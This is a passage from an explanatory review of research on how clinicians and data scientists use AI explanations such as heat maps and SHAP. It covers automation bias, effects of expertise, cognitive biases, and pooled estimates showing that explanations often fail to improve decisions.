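With the biased model, heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study doesn't rule out a useful gain. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without any AI.

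The maps had a good chance of helping, since they highlighted the fault. But a clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone still has to infer that the model is using the patient's age, and then decide how far to discount the prediction.

The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline. The comparison between clinicians with and without maps avoids this problem because clinicians were randomly assigned to see maps or not. The study can't show what happens when a clinician can examine the patient, or has used the same model for months and learned what mistakes it makes.

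*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heat maps also added little. The surgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it might have come as much from seeing the scan a third time as from the map.

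The same review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as low risk for bias, meaning their design was unlikely to distort the results. Even some of those eight provide little evidence about clinical decisions. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave heat maps high ratings for clarity and trust. Another tested three kinds of explanation on 118 people who were not medical experts.

### How much experience protects people

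Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when better information contradicts it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of it, including two that compared medical readers with different levels of experience. In one, Bond and colleagues had 30 doctors interpret ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In the other, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists score mammograms. The table shows how often each group was right.

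| Group | Without wrong advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs: cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| ECGs: other doctors | 86.4% | 27.4% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |

The groups were small, but in both studies experienced readers resisted wrong advice better and still lost about 40 points of accuracy. These losses are much larger than the 11 points in Jabbour's study. One likely reason is that Jabbour and colleagues scored three diagnoses for each patient, and a biased model may not be wrong about all of them.

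Inexperienced radiologists were more likely to accept a risk category that was too high, but radiologists at all three experience levels made similar numbers of errors of omission. A model that overlooks disease may therefore mislead senior radiologists about as often as junior ones.

Knowledge of the specific task also helps. Kücking and colleagues studied 210 nurses and doctors and found that those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong advice about wounds. Scepticism about AI helps less than people might expect. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but still relied on it.

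### Data scientists who misread their own tools

Data scientists use explanations to find faults in a model before other people use it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested how well this works. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted those problems in a set of American census records. Eleven other data scientists received the records, a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve for each feature and so can be read directly from its charts.

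One planted fault concerned missing ages. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average. The model learned this shortcut, so its predictions jumped at exactly that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed, although one question asked about the relationship between age and income. Three noticed that two features contained the same information about education, and three questioned the arbitrary way the researchers had grouped working hours. Only one saw that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

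Ten participants recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work on current data, but the researchers had asked them about this directly. Every participant had a tool, so the exercise doesn't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without one.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a standard tutorial. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants leaned towards putting the model into use despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists leaned this way less often. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a similar difference in interviews and observations of 23 data scientists. Novices used these tools out of curiosity, while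 experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution.

### How AI training changes what people see

An engineer who designs an explanation may misjudge how other people will read it. To compare readers with and without AI training, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 53 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently:

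- The first gave reasons in conversational English.
- The second stated each move, such as "I will move right".
- The third displayed unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. All three robots chose the move with the highest Q-value. The conversational reasons came from a program trained to produce what a person might say in the same situation.

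Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how much confidence they inspired. Overall, they preferred the robot that gave reasons, which were the most plausible of the three explanations. Only the numbers came directly from the robot's decision process, but without labels they were almost useless to a reader.

The two groups disagreed about the other robots. AI students had about twice the odds of people without training of ranking the robot with numbers higher. The students found it harder to understand than the robot that stated its moves, yet judged it more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers, which were Q-values, to debug the robot, although Q-values don't show why it came to prefer one move over another.

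People without training often valued plain statements because the statements confirmed that the robot was doing what it said. Some were impressed by the numbers, but for the opposite reason from the students. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

The students and online workers differed in more than AI training, and the study measured rankings instead of decisions. But other research also suggests that a little training can be risky. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with minimal knowledge of AI tended to avoid it, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and people with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way.

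### Biases with direct tests and biases inferred from psychology

Kliegr and colleagues chose the twenty biases in their review based on how the biases relate to features of a rule, such as its length, the order of its conditions and the statistics shown beside it.

One of the biases is insensitivity to sample size. A rule's confidence is how often it is right when it applies, and its support is the share of all cases in which it applies and is right. Suppose one rule about films has 80% confidence and 10% support, while another has 90% confidence and 1% support. People tend to favour the second rule because they give too much weight to confidence. But in a set of 1,000 films, the first rule would be right for 100 of the 125 films it applies to, and the second for about 10 of 11. A single different rating could lower the first rule's confidence from 80% to 79% and the second's from 91% to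 82%.

Psychologists have found that even colleagues who know statistics make this error, and that people make fewer errors with frequencies such as "80 out of 100" than with percentages. It is reasonable to expect the same with machine-learned rules, but this is an inference.

In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on AI explanations, narrowing 285 papers to 37, and identified four ways in which biases and explanations interact. Biases can influence the design of explanation methods and distort the user studies that evaluate them. Explanations can also make some biases worse and reduce others. For instance, an explanation may encourage overreliance or correct an inflated idea of what an algorithm can do.

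Brand (2023), summarizing the review, reports that the 37 papers yielded 53 biases. The reviewers identified some of these themselves where a paper had not named one, so 53 is not a count of experimentally confirmed biases. Research with human participants has grown since then. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2025) draws on 229 papers from 26,290 search results, though its selection criteria differ.

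The evidence for individual biases varies widely:

| Bias | Evidence in work on AI explanations or advice |
|---|---|
| Overreliance | Many direct tests, including some with clinicians |
| Belief bias | Direct tests, mostly with online workers |
| Order effects | Direct tests, with small or conflicting results |
| Anchoring on advice | Direct tests, including one in pathology |
| Anchoring on a displayed explanation | Suspected, but not separated from imprecise marking |
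| Insensitivity to sample size | Inferred from general psychology |

### What the reviews and pooled estimates find

Romeo and Conti selected 35 peer-reviewed experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, 11 of them about healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. They describe the results without combining them into a single estimate. They searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance" and left out preprints and conference papers, so their selection is a good source on what influences overreliance, but not on how common it is.

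They conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In their review, Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations were mentally tiring, while Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple ones made people more vulnerable to wrong advice. Naiseh and colleagues found that offering several formats did not help people detect errors. Checking the advice seems more promising. In Kupfer and colleagues' study of hiring, people who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling people that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision did not.

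Three of the 35 studies found selective agreement instead of automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more likely to act on an algorithm's low score if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. This resembles belief bias, because people accepted the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype.

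*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest pooled study. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations on average, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. People still did better with AI advice than without it, but they often misjudged when to follow it.

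This result was not detectably different when the AI provided an explanation. That comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because the experiments with explanations also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and models. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* points out that researchers with similar goals measure their results in different ways. This also makes pooling difficult in this field.

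### Opposite effects behind an average near zero

An average effect near zero can mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some cases and do harm in others. Romeo and Conti describe an example of the second, in which Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heat maps with mammograms. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Overall, the maps made no significant difference.

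If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, and an explanation raises accuracy by $a$ points in those cases and lowers it by $b$ points in the others, the average change is

$$p\,a-(1-p)\,b$$

Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by $a = 5$ points when the AI is right and lowers it by $b = 20$ points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the average change is $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 20 = 0$. At another hospital where the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation lowers accuracy by an average of 5 points.

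A study that includes only correct advice would measure the gain of 5 but not the loss. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation stated in the paper. Its favourable result therefore doesn't show that explanations help clinicians judge when to follow advice.

Effects can also cancel out across experiments. If the true effects of explanations followed a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, about a quarter of the experiments would have a benefit greater than 0.2 and another quarter a harm greater than 0.2. Vaccaro and colleagues found a split of this kind. People and AI together did better than the better of the two alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

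Averages can also hide harm to particular patients. In Jabbour's study, predictions without heat maps raised accuracy by 2.9 points when the model was reasonably accurate and lowered it by 11.3 when it was biased. If a hospital's model were biased only for patients over 80, and they made up one patient in ten, average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points at these rates. The hospital might conclude that the model was working well, even though patients over 80 received less accurate diagnoses than they would have without it.
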